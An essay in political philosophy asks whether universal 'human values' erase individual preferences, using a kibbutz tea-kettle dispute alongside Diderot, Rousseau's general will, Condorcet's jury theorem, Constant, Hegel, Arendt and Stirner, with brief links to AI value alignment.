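# Do universal human values erase individual preferences?

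## What the question is and how the argument runs

A value specification states which values or preferences a law, an institution or a machine should serve, and how to find them. Some specifications list what all human beings need, or want, or would want on reflection, and say that institutions should provide it. Critics suspect that if a person's wants differ from the list, others may treat those wants as mere selfishness, which nobody has to answer. Readers of Rousseau have raised this complaint against his general will, the will of a people directed at its common interest, and Max Stirner raised it in the 1840s against the idea of "Man".

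The Israeli kibbutz, a rural community with shared property and meals, is a useful small case for this question. *Kibbutz* (Carmon and Palgi, 2012), an encyclopedia article on the movement's first century, reports that in the 1950s members argued bitterly over whether couples might own tea-kettles. Opponents feared that people with kettles would spend less time in the communal dining hall. The worry was reasonable, since most members ate there three times a day, and *The collective and the individual in contemporary kibbutz dining rooms* describes the old dining room as the main hub of social life and the fullest expression of the communal ideology. Members also worked together, shared showers and lived in housing that minimised privacy. As *Law in the Kibbutz* (1976) explains, neighbours therefore learned of disturbing behaviour at once and could make their displeasure felt.

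Suppose that one member wants a kettle because she likes to drink her tea alone. She is invented (the quarrel was about couples), but *Leaving the Loners Alone*, a psychology paper on how groups treat solitary people, describes some people like her, who find time alone pleasant and productive without being shy or disliking company. Suppose too that her neighbours defend the dining hall with a claim about human nature, perhaps one from the psychologists Baumeister and Leary, whom *The Joy and the Pain of Being Alone* quotes as saying that human beings have "a pervasive drive" to form lasting relationships. The neighbours argue that because everyone needs company, no one should have a kettle.

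### Five meanings of "human values"

The plainest reading of "everyone needs company" is as an empirical claim that every human being values company. A single sincere exception would refute it, but the tea-drinker probably isn't one. Most people, whatever their taste for solitude, regard their time with others as mostly positive, according to *Leaving the Loners Alone*, and Baumeister and Leary speak only of a minimum quantity of relationships. She can value company and still want her tea alone. More generally, people who hold the same values may rank or understand them differently, according to slides from the Values Lab, so a true list of universally held values could settle very few quarrels.

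The neighbours might instead mean a value that every human being ought to hold. Someone who places no value on company would then be mistaken, so their existence wouldn't refute the claim. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosopher's survey of what AI systems might serve, Gabriel (2020) gives the example of someone who spends his life counting blades of grass, even though this harms his health and relationships. Philosophers who think reason governs our goals as well as how we pursue them regard his goal as worthless, however much he wants it. Gabriel adds that this view of reason is contested, and that even its supporters agree on little about which goals reason requires.

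"Human values" can also mean the values of the typical or average person. This is a statistic, so any number of people can differ from it. *The Many Ways of Experiencing Solitude* reports that people with different personalities seek solitude out or avoid it. A planner could use an average over all of them to decide how many chairs to put in the dining hall, but could not learn anything about the tea-drinker from it. Using the average becomes a problem when an institution treats it as a description of each member. The institution then builds for the general human, meaning the standard, typical or ideal human being whose values a specification treats as everyone's.

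Political philosophers more often mean the interests that people share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* calls an interest "common" when every citizen has it to a similar degree, and "abstract" when quite different facilities could serve it. Examples include bodily security and a fair chance at the more attractive positions in society. If company is such an interest, the dining hall is one way to serve it, and others may leave more room for kettles.

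Finally, the phrase can mean whatever a fair procedure would yield. Gabriel favours this reading for AI. Because people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, he thinks the task is to find a fair way to choose principles rather than to find the one true moral theory. The kibbutz had an actual procedure, a General Assembly in which all members were supposed to take part. It even decided whether a member would go on to higher education and what she would study. A vote against kettles in that assembly does not show what the tea-drinker wants or should want. She joined voluntarily and the vote binds her, but whether the procedure was fair remains an open question.

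Writers often leave the choice among these meanings open. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, finds that researchers frequently do not specify what they mean by the term. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call it a flexible expression that people tend to understand only intuitively. *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*, an online post, recommends the phrase because it is noncommittal and keeps attention on problems its author finds more central. Vagueness may be fine for an engineer who does not yet have to pick any values, but it does harm in the dispute over the kettle because it lets a speaker show that most people enjoy company and then conclude that she ought to enjoy it too.

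### Preferences, interests and values

A preference is a comparison that belongs to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "A prefers X to Y" and distinguishes it from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. The member prefers tea in her room to tea in the hall, but she might not if the hall were quieter. Similarly, *Who enjoys solitude?*, a psychological study of people's motives for being alone, notes that a preference for solitude on some occasion may reflect the options available rather than the person's interests or values.

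The philosopher Joel Feinberg argues in *Harm and Self-Interest* that a person has an interest in something when she has a stake in it, meaning that she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. She does not always have to want it, since health is in the interest of a person who does not care about it. Wanting it is not enough either. Football fans with no money on the match may desperately want their team to win, but few of them have a stake in the result. A want creates a stake only if it is fairly deep-rooted and stable, and if the person can reasonably hope for its object and can influence it. By this test, a settled wish for an hour alone each day probably creates an interest, but a passing wish for a quiet evening does not.

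Feinberg's account is "want-regarding", a label he takes from the political theorist Brian Barry. It holds that a person's ultimate goals are in her interest because she wants them, so if her wants changed, her interests would too. The rival "ideal-regarding" theory holds that it is also in her interest to become a better person, with finer tastes and a stronger character, whatever she wants. The choice of theory matters to the tea-drinker because neighbours who hold the ideal-regarding one can tell her that becoming sociable would benefit her even though she has no wish to be sociable. Feinberg would answer that sociability may be a good trait without being good *for* her. He wants to keep a person's goodness separate from her well-being, and thinks we praise good character more forcefully when we do not also have to pretend that it always benefits the person who has it.

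Gabriel roughly defines values as concerning what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. In practice, any institution has to work with people's beliefs about these things. A value applies beyond the holder's own case. If the member thinks that some privacy belongs in any decent life, she has a reason to want kettles for her neighbours too. Preferences are still connected to values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a value but is not itself a value. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that writers on AI rarely discuss the difference explicitly, and that a method that treats all feedback alike cannot distinguish a deep moral commitment from a superficial preference.

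### Private interests and selfish ones

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the common good describes a person's private life as her pursuit of her own distinct set of projects. Selfish behaviour is narrower, since the encyclopedia's *Altruism* entry applies the word "selfish" to behaviour motivated solely by the desire to benefit oneself.

The kibbutz offers an example of a preference that is private but not selfish. Children there slept and ate in a children's home from their first days, and parents usually had up to two hours with them in the late afternoon. According to Carmon and Palgi, part of the theory was that this would make both parents and children less selfish. When some communities later let children sleep at home, the Los Angeles Times (1987) spoke to a mother who had pushed for the change, mainly because she wanted a more intensive family life. Her wish is private,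 since it concerns her own family, but it would be odd to call it selfish. As Feinberg describes it, a loving parent has a stake in her child's good and wants that good for its own sake. The encyclopedia's entry on altruism has a purer example, a parent who sets aside resources so that her children will prosper long after her death, when their prosperity can give her no pleasure.

An unselfish private wish can still leave other people worse off. The same newspaper story quotes Yehuda Ben Gigi, who had come to the kibbutz of Huqoq 25 years earlier to live in a society of mutual help. Now that his young children slept at home, he and his wife could no longer go to meetings or visit friends at night. Each side had a point, and calling the mother selfish would have settled the conflict without anyone comparing her wish with his loss.

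In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes a way of thinking about politics that encourages this mistake, in which citizens either set aside their local loyalties and particular affiliations to look for what they have in common, or compete in self-regarding interest groups. A wish to raise one's own children fits neither option. *Civil Society, Public Sphere, and Justice* (2017) summarises Young's own definition of the private as whatever a person chooses to withdraw from public view, as opposed to whatever public institutions shut out. Under that definition, calling the tea-drinker's evening private grants her the right to keep it out of public view, without judging the worth of her reasons.

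### The erasure argument

These distinctions make it possible to state the critics' complaint as an argument. Call it the erasure argument. It is a reconstruction, and the critics do not themselves set it out in numbered steps:

1. The specification picks out some wants as those of human beings as such.
2. It classes whatever else a person wants as merely private.
3. The merely private has no weight in a conflict.
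4. So a person's preferences count only where they match the standard.

Company is on the list and the tea-drinker's hour alone is not, so her hour alone is merely private, and the assembly owes it no consideration once it conflicts with the dining hall. The reasoning is valid as long as "count" in the conclusion means "count in a conflict", since the argument doesn't apply if nobody minds the kettle. The conclusion is also a little worse than it first looks, because even on evenings when she wants company, she gets it because company matches the standard, and her wanting it adds nothing.

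Premise (1) alone does not threaten individual preferences. One can hold that all human beings need company and still deny (2), and much of the liberal tradition does something like this. Locke, Adam Smith and John Rawls all hold what the encyclopedia's entry on the common good describes as "private individuality" conceptions, on which citizens' shared interests include shaping their lives through their own private choices. Rawls's liberty of conscience, for instance, lets a person join or leave a church without consulting anyone. On such a view, the choice of how to spend an evening may fall under a universal interest, and then the wish for a kettle is not *merely* private, even if solitary tea is not a universal value. This adds an item to the list in (1), but each person fills in that item for herself, and (2) leaves no room for an item like that. Psychologists' lists can have the same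 feature. *Linear and curvilinear associations between affinity for solitude and adjustment in adolescence* cites developmental theories on which human beings have inherent needs for autonomy and for connection, so neighbours who appealed to these theories would have to make some room for the kettle. How much room depends on which choices count as private, and the kibbutz assembly thought that a member's course of study did not.

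Other accounts deny (3). A "distributive" conception of the common good begins with the competing interests of different groups and adds a principle for how shared facilities should respond to them, so private and sectional interests count from the start. The kibbutzim reached a similar arrangement through decades of gradual change, without applying a principle. Carmon and Palgi report that families eventually had kitchenettes and commonly ate breakfast and supper at home, while the hot meal stayed in the dining hall.

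"Communal" conceptions come closest to (3), since they direct citizens to set private interests aside and reason from the interests they have as citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a family whose house is on fire: everyone should help save the house, without steering the effort towards their own bedroom. But it adds that a household must at some level respond to its members' separate interests. The comparison therefore supports (3) only on certain occasions, while the erasure argument needs (3) to hold on all of them. Much of the disagreement over communal views is about how often such occasions arise.

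### Outweighed, excluded, reinterpreted

Suppose the assembly refuses the kettle. Members may have weighed the tea-drinker's wish against the damage to the dining hall and judged the damage greater. In that case they outweighed her preference, but it still had some force, because the vote might have gone the other way if she had wanted the kettle more or if ten others had wanted one too. She can complain that they got the weights wrong, and that complaint may be serious if she loses every vote for years, but it is not the complaint in the erasure argument.

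Or the chair may have ruled that private tastes are not the assembly's business, so that members considered only what served the common life. In that case her preference was excluded, and it would have made no difference however strong it was. Exclusion is often right. A judge who would profit from a conviction must decide on the evidence and the law, and give the profit no weight. Gabriel points to preferences that arguably deserve the same treatment, such as a wish to see others fail painfully, or to control how they conduct their private lives. In these examples, the ground for exclusion is the duty of an office or the harm to someone else. Premise (3) excludes a want because it is merely the person's own. That is a much weaker ground, and a defender of the premise has to explain why it should be enough.

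The members can also refuse her in a way that sounds gentler, by telling her that she does not really want to be alone. They say that she is shy, or that people in the hall were once unkind to her, and that she really wants better company. This reinterprets her preference to match the standard, so they reach the conclusion in (4) without saying that her wishes don't matter. They might be right. Studies cited in *Who enjoys solitude?* link a preference for solitude among adults with loneliness and past ostracism, and Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who reconcile themselves to deprivation because they have known little else. But *Leaving the Loners Alone* makes clear that people who seek solitude need not be shy or anxious. Whether this woman really wants company is therefore a question of fact, and the members could be wrong about it. They can't test their claim if they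 treat her protests as further proof of shyness, but they could lend her a kettle for a month and see whether she still comes to supper.

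## The general will in Diderot and Rousseau

In 1755 Denis Diderot published a short article called "Natural Right" in the French *Encyclopédie*, which he edited. He came close to asserting premise (3) of the erasure argument, that merely private wants have no weight in a conflict. Diderot asked who may decide what is just, and he argued with an imaginary opponent to reach his answer, which was the human race as a whole, through its general will.

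### Diderot's violent reasoner

Diderot, in *Encyclopedic Liberty*, an English selection from the *Encyclopédie*, calls this opponent "our violent reasoner". The man's passions are so strong that life is a burden to him unless he satisfies them, and satisfying them means harming other people. He admits that he brings terror among mankind, but says he must either be unhappy or make others unhappy, and nobody is dearer to him than he is to himself. He also insists that he is fair. If his happiness requires other people's deaths, then anyone whom he disturbs in the same way may kill him. He is therefore applying a general principle, at the risk of his own life, rather than asking for a special exemption.

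Most of Diderot's replies concern the terms of this exchange. The man stakes one life and gains power over an infinity of lives. Nobody knows whether the danger he accepts equals the danger he imposes. Even if the bargain favoured the others, he would have no authority to make them accept it, since a person who says "I want to live" has as good a case as one who says "I want to die". Diderot adds that it is absurd to make others desire what one desires oneself. The tea-drinker could make the same objection to her sociable neighbours. Finally, Diderot objects that the man has made himself both judge and plaintiff.

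Diderot builds on this last reply. He argues that if no individual may judge his own case, the whole species must decide. Particular wills are suspect because they can be good or evil, whereas the general will is always good, because the human race's only passion is the good of all. If animals could tell us their thoughts and vote in a general assembly, he adds, we would have to summon them too. He concludes that a man who listens only to his particular will is the enemy of the human race. In his view, anyone who refuses to reason about justice has renounced his human condition, and the rest of the species must treat him as a wild beast, while someone who learns the truth and still won't conform to it is mad or evil.

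This sounds like the harshest form of the erasure argument, but the tea-drinker would do better under Diderot's rule than his tone suggests. He tells his reader that she has "the most sacred natural rights" to everything the entire species does not contest. Only her neighbours contest the tea-drinker's kettle, so she has a right to it. Taken literally, this test would stop the violent reasoner and hardly anyone else. Diderot probably means something a little stricter, because he also describes the general will as the reasoning each person does, while his passions are silent, about what people may demand of one another. Spector (2019), in *Rousseau and Diderot*, a study of the two men's friendship and quarrel, reads this as a norm of reciprocity. Such a norm sets out what the tea-drinker owes her neighbours but leaves her free to like what she likes.

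Diderot therefore does not let the particular will act as judge, but he still allows private interests to be considered. For him, the enemy of the human race is the man who listens *only* to his own will. Spector also quotes a note that Diderot had added ten years earlier to his translation of the English moralist Shaftesbury, where Diderot holds that a creature's particular interest is inseparable from the interest of its species.

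Diderot's treatment of dissent is worrying because it leaves no place for someone who reasons carefully and reaches a different view of justice. He allows only for people who refuse to reason and people who refuse to obey what reason has shown. The human race never meets to settle such a disagreement. Diderot tells the inquirer to consult the laws of civilised nations, the customs of "savage and barbaric peoples", the tacit agreements that even thieves keep, and the feelings of indignation and resentment. These are sensible places to look for evidence, but somebody has to interpret it, and Diderot also praises "august mortals" whose particular wills combine the authority and the infallibility of the general will. A ruler who believed he was one of them could treat any critic as a madman.

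The suspicion of particular wills is older than Diderot. In *The General Will before Rousseau*, the historian Patrick Riley traces the phrase "general will" to 1644, when the theologian Antoine Arnauld used it for God's will to save all human beings. The priest and philosopher Nicolas Malebranche later used it for the way God governs the world, through simple general laws rather than a separate decision for each event, so that rain falls on the sea as well as on ploughed fields. Pascal, writing between the two, asked his readers to imagine a body full of thinking members. He wrote that if the feet and hands had particular wills, they would be in order only when they submitted to the will that governs the whole body. The comparison makes private wants look unreasonable from the start, because a foot, unlike a person, has no life apart from the body.

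### Rousseau's objection

Jean-Jacques Rousseau took the phrase "general will" from his friend Diderot and then used it to argue against him. By 1757 the two were quarrelling in public and in private, partly over whether a taste for solitude counted against a man's character. Rousseau had left Paris for the country, and when he read in Diderot's new play that only the wicked man lives alone, he took the line as a personal insult. Diderot also wrote to him, as Spector reports, that a hermit is a very bizarre kind of citizen.

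Rousseau's philosophical reply is in the Geneva Manuscript, a draft of *The Social Contract* that he did not publish. In its second chapter, which he first titled "That there is naturally no general society among men", he argues that the human race is only a collection of individuals. To have a will of its own, it would have to be what he calls a moral person, a body that unites its members' wills and has something like a common sensibility. A political community might become such a body, but in his view humanity has not, because the needs that bring people together also make them rivals, and the strong use the resulting society to exploit the weak.

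Diderot could answer that his general will doesn't require the species to exist as a single body with a mind of its own, because it can be a standard that each person works out by reasoning. Rousseau grants this. His second objection is that knowing the standard gives nobody a reason to follow it. He recasts the violent reasoner as an "independent man" who no longer has murderous passions and mainly wants to preserve himself. This man would gladly keep the rules if he were sure that others would keep them towards him. Without that assurance, a just man is exposed to any injury that stronger people choose to inflict and may not make up for it at the expense of anyone weaker. So the independent man asks for guarantees, and says it's no use teaching him what justice is without "showing me what interest I have in being just".

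This is a fair challenge, although Rousseau simplifies his opponent. Spector points out that Diderot, in a later article on Greek philosophy, held that a few vague notions of justice and the fear of reprisals would not prevent crimes among people without conventions or leaders. Rousseau's reason for objecting matters more for the erasure argument. He attacks a universal standard because no one has shown the individual how it serves his interests, and he would have had no reason to raise this if he thought private interest counted for nothing.

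Rousseau's solution is to make the general will belong to a political community instead of the human race. A state can give the independent man the guarantees he wants because its laws bind everyone and it can enforce them. But the standard then covers only fellow citizens, and Rousseau restricted citizenship to men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* notes that women in his republic live under the laws but have no voice in determining the general will. Whatever the theory does with men's interests, it plainly excludes women, whose interests reach the assembly only if their husbands and brothers think of them.

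### Pluses and minuses

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau distinguishes the general will, which aims only at the common interest, from the will of all, which aims at private interest and is merely the sum of particular wills (II.3, in G. D. H. Cole's translation, *The Social Contract and Discourses*, 1923). He says that if we take away from the particular wills "the pluses and minuses" that cancel one another, the general will remains as the sum of the differences.

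This arithmetic can be read statistically. Suppose five citizens must decide how much to spend on a road, and the right amount for the community is 100. Four of them have private reasons for wanting more or less, so the amounts the five want differ from 100 by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. These differences add up to zero, so the average of the five amounts is 100.

If the citizen who wants 120 organises a faction and everyone joins it except the one who wants 90, the differences become 20, 20, 20, 20 and −10. They add up to 70, and the average rises to 114. A majority vote would give 120, since four of the five now ask for that. This fits what Rousseau goes on to say. If well-informed citizens deliberated without communicating with each other, he thinks, the many small differences would always yield the general will. Factions, in his view, make the differences fewer and the result less general.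 If factions must exist, he wants them to be many and equal.

On this reading, each preference has weight. If one of five citizens raises her wish by 10, the average rises by 2. Others can outweigh her, but nobody excludes her wish or tells her she secretly wanted something else.

The reading leaves out a good deal, however. It assumes that 100 is the right amount and that people's private interests scatter evenly around it. If all five own carts, they may all want to spend too much on roads, and no amount of cancelling will remove an error that they share. The average of the wishes is also just their sum divided by five, so it is the will of all in another form, although Rousseau insists that the two wills often differ. And many decisions do not come as quantities. An assembly can average five budgets, but there is nothing halfway between allowing kettles and forbidding them. (It could allow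 one kettle for every two households, but that is a new proposal and not the average of the old ones.)

Another reading fits better with a note that Rousseau attached to the passage. He quotes the Marquis d'Argenson as saying that two particular interests agree by opposing a third, and adds that all interests agree by opposing the interest of each. Suppose that each of the five would most like the other four to pay for the road while she pays nothing. Each exemption has one supporter and four opponents, so all five fail. But everyone prefers a road that all pay for to no road, so that proposal survives. The wishes for special treatment cancel out, but each citizen's interest in having a road remains, and that interest is why the law is in the common interest at all.

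The tea-drinker's wish would also survive this kind of cancelling, because she is happy for everyone to have a kettle and so isn't asking for an exemption. If her neighbours vote her down, they need a reason other than the cancelling.

### What the sovereign may ask

For Rousseau the sovereign is the whole body of citizens when it makes laws. In II.4 he limits what it may demand. Each citizen gives up only the part of his powers, goods and liberty that the community needs to control. The sovereign cannot impose burdens that are useless to the community or burden one subject more than another. A law must come from all and apply to all, and the general will loses its natural soundness when it turns to a particular person or object. Each man may use as he pleases whatever these general rules leave alone.

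The same chapter contains Rousseau's most direct statement about private interest. He asks why the general will is always right and why everyone wants the happiness of each. He answers that every voter takes the word "each" to mean himself and thinks of himself when he votes for all. He concludes that equality of rights and the idea of justice come from "the preference each man gives to himself". This is hard to reconcile with the view that private interest is an impurity to be removed. In Rousseau's account, law starts from self-preference, and the requirement that laws apply to everyone turns it into something that other people can accept.

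The mechanism works only if citizens are in substantially similar situations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Rousseau knew about this condition, but modern states rarely meet it. If a law would burden me, I have a reason to vote against it, and if everyone is in the same position, no burdensome law will pass. But where citizens differ widely in wealth, occupation, culture or way of life, the same law affects them differently, and a voter can't learn its general effect by imagining it applied to himself. For example, a rule that no one may own a kettle applies equally to every member of the kibbutz, but the tea-drinker bears the whole burden. Members who like the dining hall lose nothing, so they have no selfish reason to oppose the rule.

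II.4 has a second weakness. Rousseau says that people surrender only what matters to the community, but he immediately adds that the sovereign alone judges what matters. The limit still gives citizens a standard, since they can object that a law is useless and therefore illegitimate. However, they can take that complaint only to the assembly that passed the law, and Rousseau rejects the idea that individuals keep natural rights they could hold against the assembly.

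The phrase that has most damaged Rousseau's reputation, "forced to be free", comes earlier, in I.7. Rousseau considers a man whose particular will differs from his general will as a citizen. This man regards what he owes to the common cause as a gift, and wants the rights of a citizen without the duties of a subject. Rousseau says that the whole body shall compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, and that this means only that he will be forced to be free.

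Rousseau's account of the man's preferences is less sinister than the phrase. He accurately describes the man as wanting to benefit from other people's contributions, and doesn't claim that he secretly wants to pay his taxes. Rousseau rejects this wish because the community would collapse if everyone acted on it. He uses the word "free" because the law, by binding each citizen to the country, protects him from personal dependence on anyone else. The encyclopedia calls this republican freedom, meaning security from the kind of power a master has over a slave. A tax evader whom the police arrest does have that security, and he would lose it if everyone could ignore the law.

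So in this case, the man's own interest and the interests of others outweigh his private wish. Still, Rousseau would have been wiser to say that the law forces the man to obey and also protects his freedom. Calling the compulsion itself freedom makes it sound as though the man has lost nothing, and it opened the way to Isaiah Berlin's later charge that such arguments are used to justify coercing people in the name of a "real" self.

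### The outvoted citizen

The man in I.7 breaks the law. A citizen who obeys a law she voted against is a harder case for Rousseau, because he promised a form of association in which each person obeys only himself, and she appears to be obeying her neighbours.

Rousseau replies in IV.2 that she has misunderstood the question on the ballot. The assembly asks citizens whether a proposal conforms to the general will, which is also theirs, not whether they approve of it. Each voter gives an opinion on that point, and counting the votes reveals the answer. For Rousseau, if the majority disagrees with her, this proves only that she was mistaken about the general will. Had her opinion won, she would have achieved the opposite of what she willed, and so would not have been free.

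The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many commentators find this unconvincing. Why should losing a vote show that I was wrong? The best available answer comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, more than twenty years after *The Social Contract*. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one correct, and that each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the correct one. With three voters, the chance that all are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority therefore has a 64.8 per cent chance of being right, which is better than any one voter alone. With 101 voters the chance rises to about 98 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

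The political scientist Bernard Grofman and the sociologist Scott Feld used the theorem to interpret Rousseau in *Rousseau's General Will* (1988). They took him to hold that there is a common good, that citizens have fallible opinions about it, and that a majority of citizens who sincerely try to identify it is more reliable than any one of them. On this reading, being outvoted gives a citizen evidence that she was mistaken. If she thought a law was against the common interest and most of her equally competent neighbours disagreed, she would be stubborn to give their judgment no weight.

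The weight she should give the result depends on the margin. If she starts with no view about which answer is more likely, and every voter, herself included, is right 60 per cent of the time, then a majority of 51 to 50 has only a 60 per cent chance of being right. The other hundred votes cancel, so the result is no better evidence than one voter's opinion. On the same assumptions, a majority of 61 to 40 is almost certainly right. The figure of 98 per cent is an average over all the votes such an assembly might hold, so it can't justify the claim that a narrow defeat proves the loser wrong. Rousseau's advice that the winning side should come closer to unanimity the more serious the question is fits this better than his word "proves".

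The theorem's assumptions are demanding. There must be a correct answer, and a quarrel over kettles may not have one. There must also be only two options, because with three or more, majority preferences can run in a circle. The voters must be better than chance. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time, so being outvoted is evidence that one was right. Finally, the voters must be independent. Rousseau's remark that citizens should not communicate looks like a crude way to secure this, but David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron, in 1989 replies to Grofman and Feld in the same journal, argued that independence doesn't require silence. Voters may discuss a proposal and persuade one another with reasons, but they undermine the result if they adopt an opinion simply because someone else holds it.

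A defender of the tea-drinker should worry most about the theorem's assumption that voters are competent. People who enjoy the dining hall may all underestimate, for the same reason, how hard it is for someone else to have no hour alone. On that question they could easily be worse than chance, and their errors would not be independent. The theorem therefore gives majorities the least support on questions where a minority's experience differs from theirs.

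On the jury reading, members should not vote on the basis of their private preferences. A member who votes for kettles merely because she wants one has answered the wrong question. But the group's decision can still take those preferences into account. When conscientious members ask whether a ban serves the common interest, they have to consider what people who want kettles would lose, because they are members too. The encyclopedia describes such theories as treating the general will as a way of seeking outcomes that satisfy individuals' preferences. Judges do something similar when they ignore their own wishes and weigh those of the parties.

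IV.2 involves a reinterpretation that the theorem can't remove. Suppose the tea-drinker accepts the evidence and now agrees that the common interest is against kettles. She can still want a kettle, and on balance she may want it more than she wants the common interest to prevail. Rousseau tells her that winning the vote would have been "the opposite" of her will. That is true of her will as a citizen but not of her will as a private person, and in I.7 Rousseau himself says that she has both. He also adds, in a condition that readers often overlook, that all this holds only while the majority still has the qualities of the general will, and that once it doesn't, no one is free whichever side he takes.

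### Constant, Hegel and Arendt

The French Revolution gave Rousseau's critics their strongest examples. The Declaration of the Rights of Man (1789) called law an expression of the general will, and according to the *Editors’ Introduction* to *The General Will: The Evolution of a Concept*, Robespierre believed he saw that will at work in the Committee of Public Safety, the body that directed the Terror. In 1815 the liberal politician Benjamin Constant looked back on "this despotism of the so-called general will" and blamed it on the belief in unlimited popular power.

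In his *Principles of Politics* of that year, Constant is concerned with the amount of power rather than who holds it. He accepts that legitimate authority must rest on the general will, but argues that a society claiming unlimited sovereignty over its members creates a power that is dangerous in anyone's hands. Rousseau had reassured readers that whoever gives himself to everyone gives himself to no one in particular. Constant replies that a sovereign people can't act without delegating, so each person has in fact given himself to the few who act in the name of all. He concludes that part of every human life must lie entirely outside society's authority.

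Rousseau's defenders can partly answer Constant. Rousseau distinguished the sovereign, which only makes general laws, from the government, which applies them to particular cases, and he denied that the people could hand their sovereignty to representatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he also thought governments would almost inevitably usurp the people's power, so he had seen the danger Constant warned of. II.4 of *The Social Contract* does limit the sovereign, but Constant is right that the sovereign applies those limits to itself. Constant's state need never vote on whether the tea-drinker may have a kettle in her own room, whereas Rousseau's assembly, including the people who want to forbid kettles, must first decide whether the matter is important to the community.

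G. W. F. Hegel raised two nearly opposite objections. The first, in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), concerns "absolute freedom", the revolutionary demand that every law be directly the will of everyone. A universal will can't act until some individual or group acts for it. That group then has a particular will of its own, so its opponents see it as merely the winning faction. The group can hold only suspected intentions against its opponents, so being under suspicion becomes as bad as being guilty. The revolutionaries have also abolished the estates and other bodies that gave people a definite place in the whole, and have built nothing to replace them. Hegel concludes that they can only destroy, and that they kill people with as little thought as one gives to cutting off a head of cabbage.

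This is a powerful account of how a government might come to erase individuals in the name of everyone, but it is less accurate about Rousseau's book. The Terror condemned named people, and Rousseau says in II.4 that the general will is not competent to judge a named person. Hegel's criticism does apply to II.3, however, because Rousseau's dislike of partial associations would remove many of the groups that might stand between a citizen and the state.

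Hegel makes the other complaint in the *Philosophy of Right* (§258), where he praises Rousseau for making will the principle of the state but objects that he starts from the wills of individuals. Hegel thinks this reduces the general will to what those wills have in common, and the state to a contract whose authority depends on people's opinions and consent. His considered criticism is therefore that Rousseau based the general will too much on individual wills. If that is a fair description, the general will can't simply ignore what individuals want. Hegel was not entirely consistent, though. In his lectures on logic, he credited Rousseau with seeing that the general will need not be the will of all, and regretted only that Rousseau did not keep the distinction in view. Hegel's own ideal, in a passage quoted in the *Editors' Introduction*, is a state in which citizens' private interests and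 the universal goal are each fulfilled in the other. This leaves a place for private interests, but offers little to a citizen whose interests conflict with the universal goal.

In *On Revolution* (1963), Hannah Arendt returns to Rousseau's note about opposed interests. Nations often unite against a foreign enemy, and Arendt thinks Rousseau wanted a principle that would unite a nation without one, and found it by placing the enemy inside each citizen, in his particular will. If all interests agree by opposing the interest of each, then every citizen must join the others in opposing his own, and he can belong to the nation only by permanently rebelling against himself. She argues that Robespierre turned this into the belief that selflessness is virtue and that any interest of one's own is a sign of treachery.

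Her reading fits Diderot's sentence about the enemy of the human race rather well. It also fits Rousseau's article on political economy, where, as Riley notes in *The General Will before Rousseau*, virtue is nothing but the conformity of a person's particular will to the general will. But the rest of the note is hard to reconcile with her reading. Rousseau says that without different interests, people would hardly feel the common interest, because it would meet no obstacle. Everything would run by itself, and politics would cease to be an art. Someone who regarded particular interests as enemies to be destroyed would welcome this, but Rousseau treats the opposition of interests as a permanent condition of politics. In the next chapter, he derives justice from each man's preference for himself.

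Arendt could find better evidence in Rousseau's legislator, a founder of exceptional wisdom who gives a new people its laws. A people needs such a founder because only good citizens will vote for good laws, and only good laws can produce good citizens. In the draft that *Premiere version du Contrat social* prints, Rousseau writes that each individual sees no plan of government beyond his own happiness and hardly notices the advantages of the continual privations that good laws impose. The legislator may use neither force nor argument to change this. He instead claims divine authority, and so "persuades without convincing", although he may prescribe nothing without the people's prior consent. In II.7 Rousseau says that such a founder must feel capable of changing human nature, turning each person from a complete and solitary whole into part of a greater one.

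If the legislator succeeds in changing what people want, nobody has to outweigh, exclude or reinterpret inconvenient preferences, because the next generation will no longer have them. But if he has shaped people's desires, their consent is poor evidence that the laws suit them. It is also unclear whether anyone could bring about such a change. The kibbutz children's homes were partly an attempt to do so, and decades later some parents were still asking to have their children home at night.

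## Replies to Stirner

In *The Ego and Its Own* (1844), Max Stirner attacked the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, who had argued that believers credit God with human qualities such as love and wisdom. Feuerbach wanted to credit these qualities to the human species instead. Stirner objected that this merely put "Man" in God's place, as a new ideal that every actual person fails to meet. He recommended egoism, by which he meant refusing to serve any cause set above oneself. Three hostile reviews appeared within a year, and he answered them in *Stirner's Critics* (1845).

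That essay contains his clearest account of premise (2) of the erasure argument, which classes every want outside the standard as merely private. Stirner contrasts a person's own interests with "sacred" ones, which she ought to have whether or not she does. Someone who gives up an affair because he would lose other things he wants more is following his own interest, but if he gives it up for the sake of chastity, he is serving a sacred one. Stirner thinks a want becomes "private" or "egoistic" only when someone sets it against a sacred interest. On this account, the tea-drinker's wish for a kettle became selfish only when the neighbours decided that every member ought to love the dining hall.

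### Other people and the human essence

Feuerbach replied anonymously in *"The Essence of Christianity" in Relation to "The Ego and Its Own"* (1845). He denied that the species is an abstraction, because for any one person it means the other people who exist outside her, whom she needs and who do not share her particular limits. He also asked whether Stirner's ego was not masculine, since a man's sex already relates him to someone else. Feuerbach concluded that an individual is an egoist but also, like it or not, a communist.

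Stirner accepted most of this. In *Stirner's Critics* he says it never occurred to him to deny that the individual is "communist" in Feuerbach's sense. He also agrees that Feuerbach is human and male, but says Feuerbach is more than that, since only this particular Feuerbach could have written *The Essence of Christianity*. If the species is only other people, the two men hardly disagree, and the tea-drinker can accept both that she needs her neighbours and that this need doesn't settle how many evenings she should spend with them.

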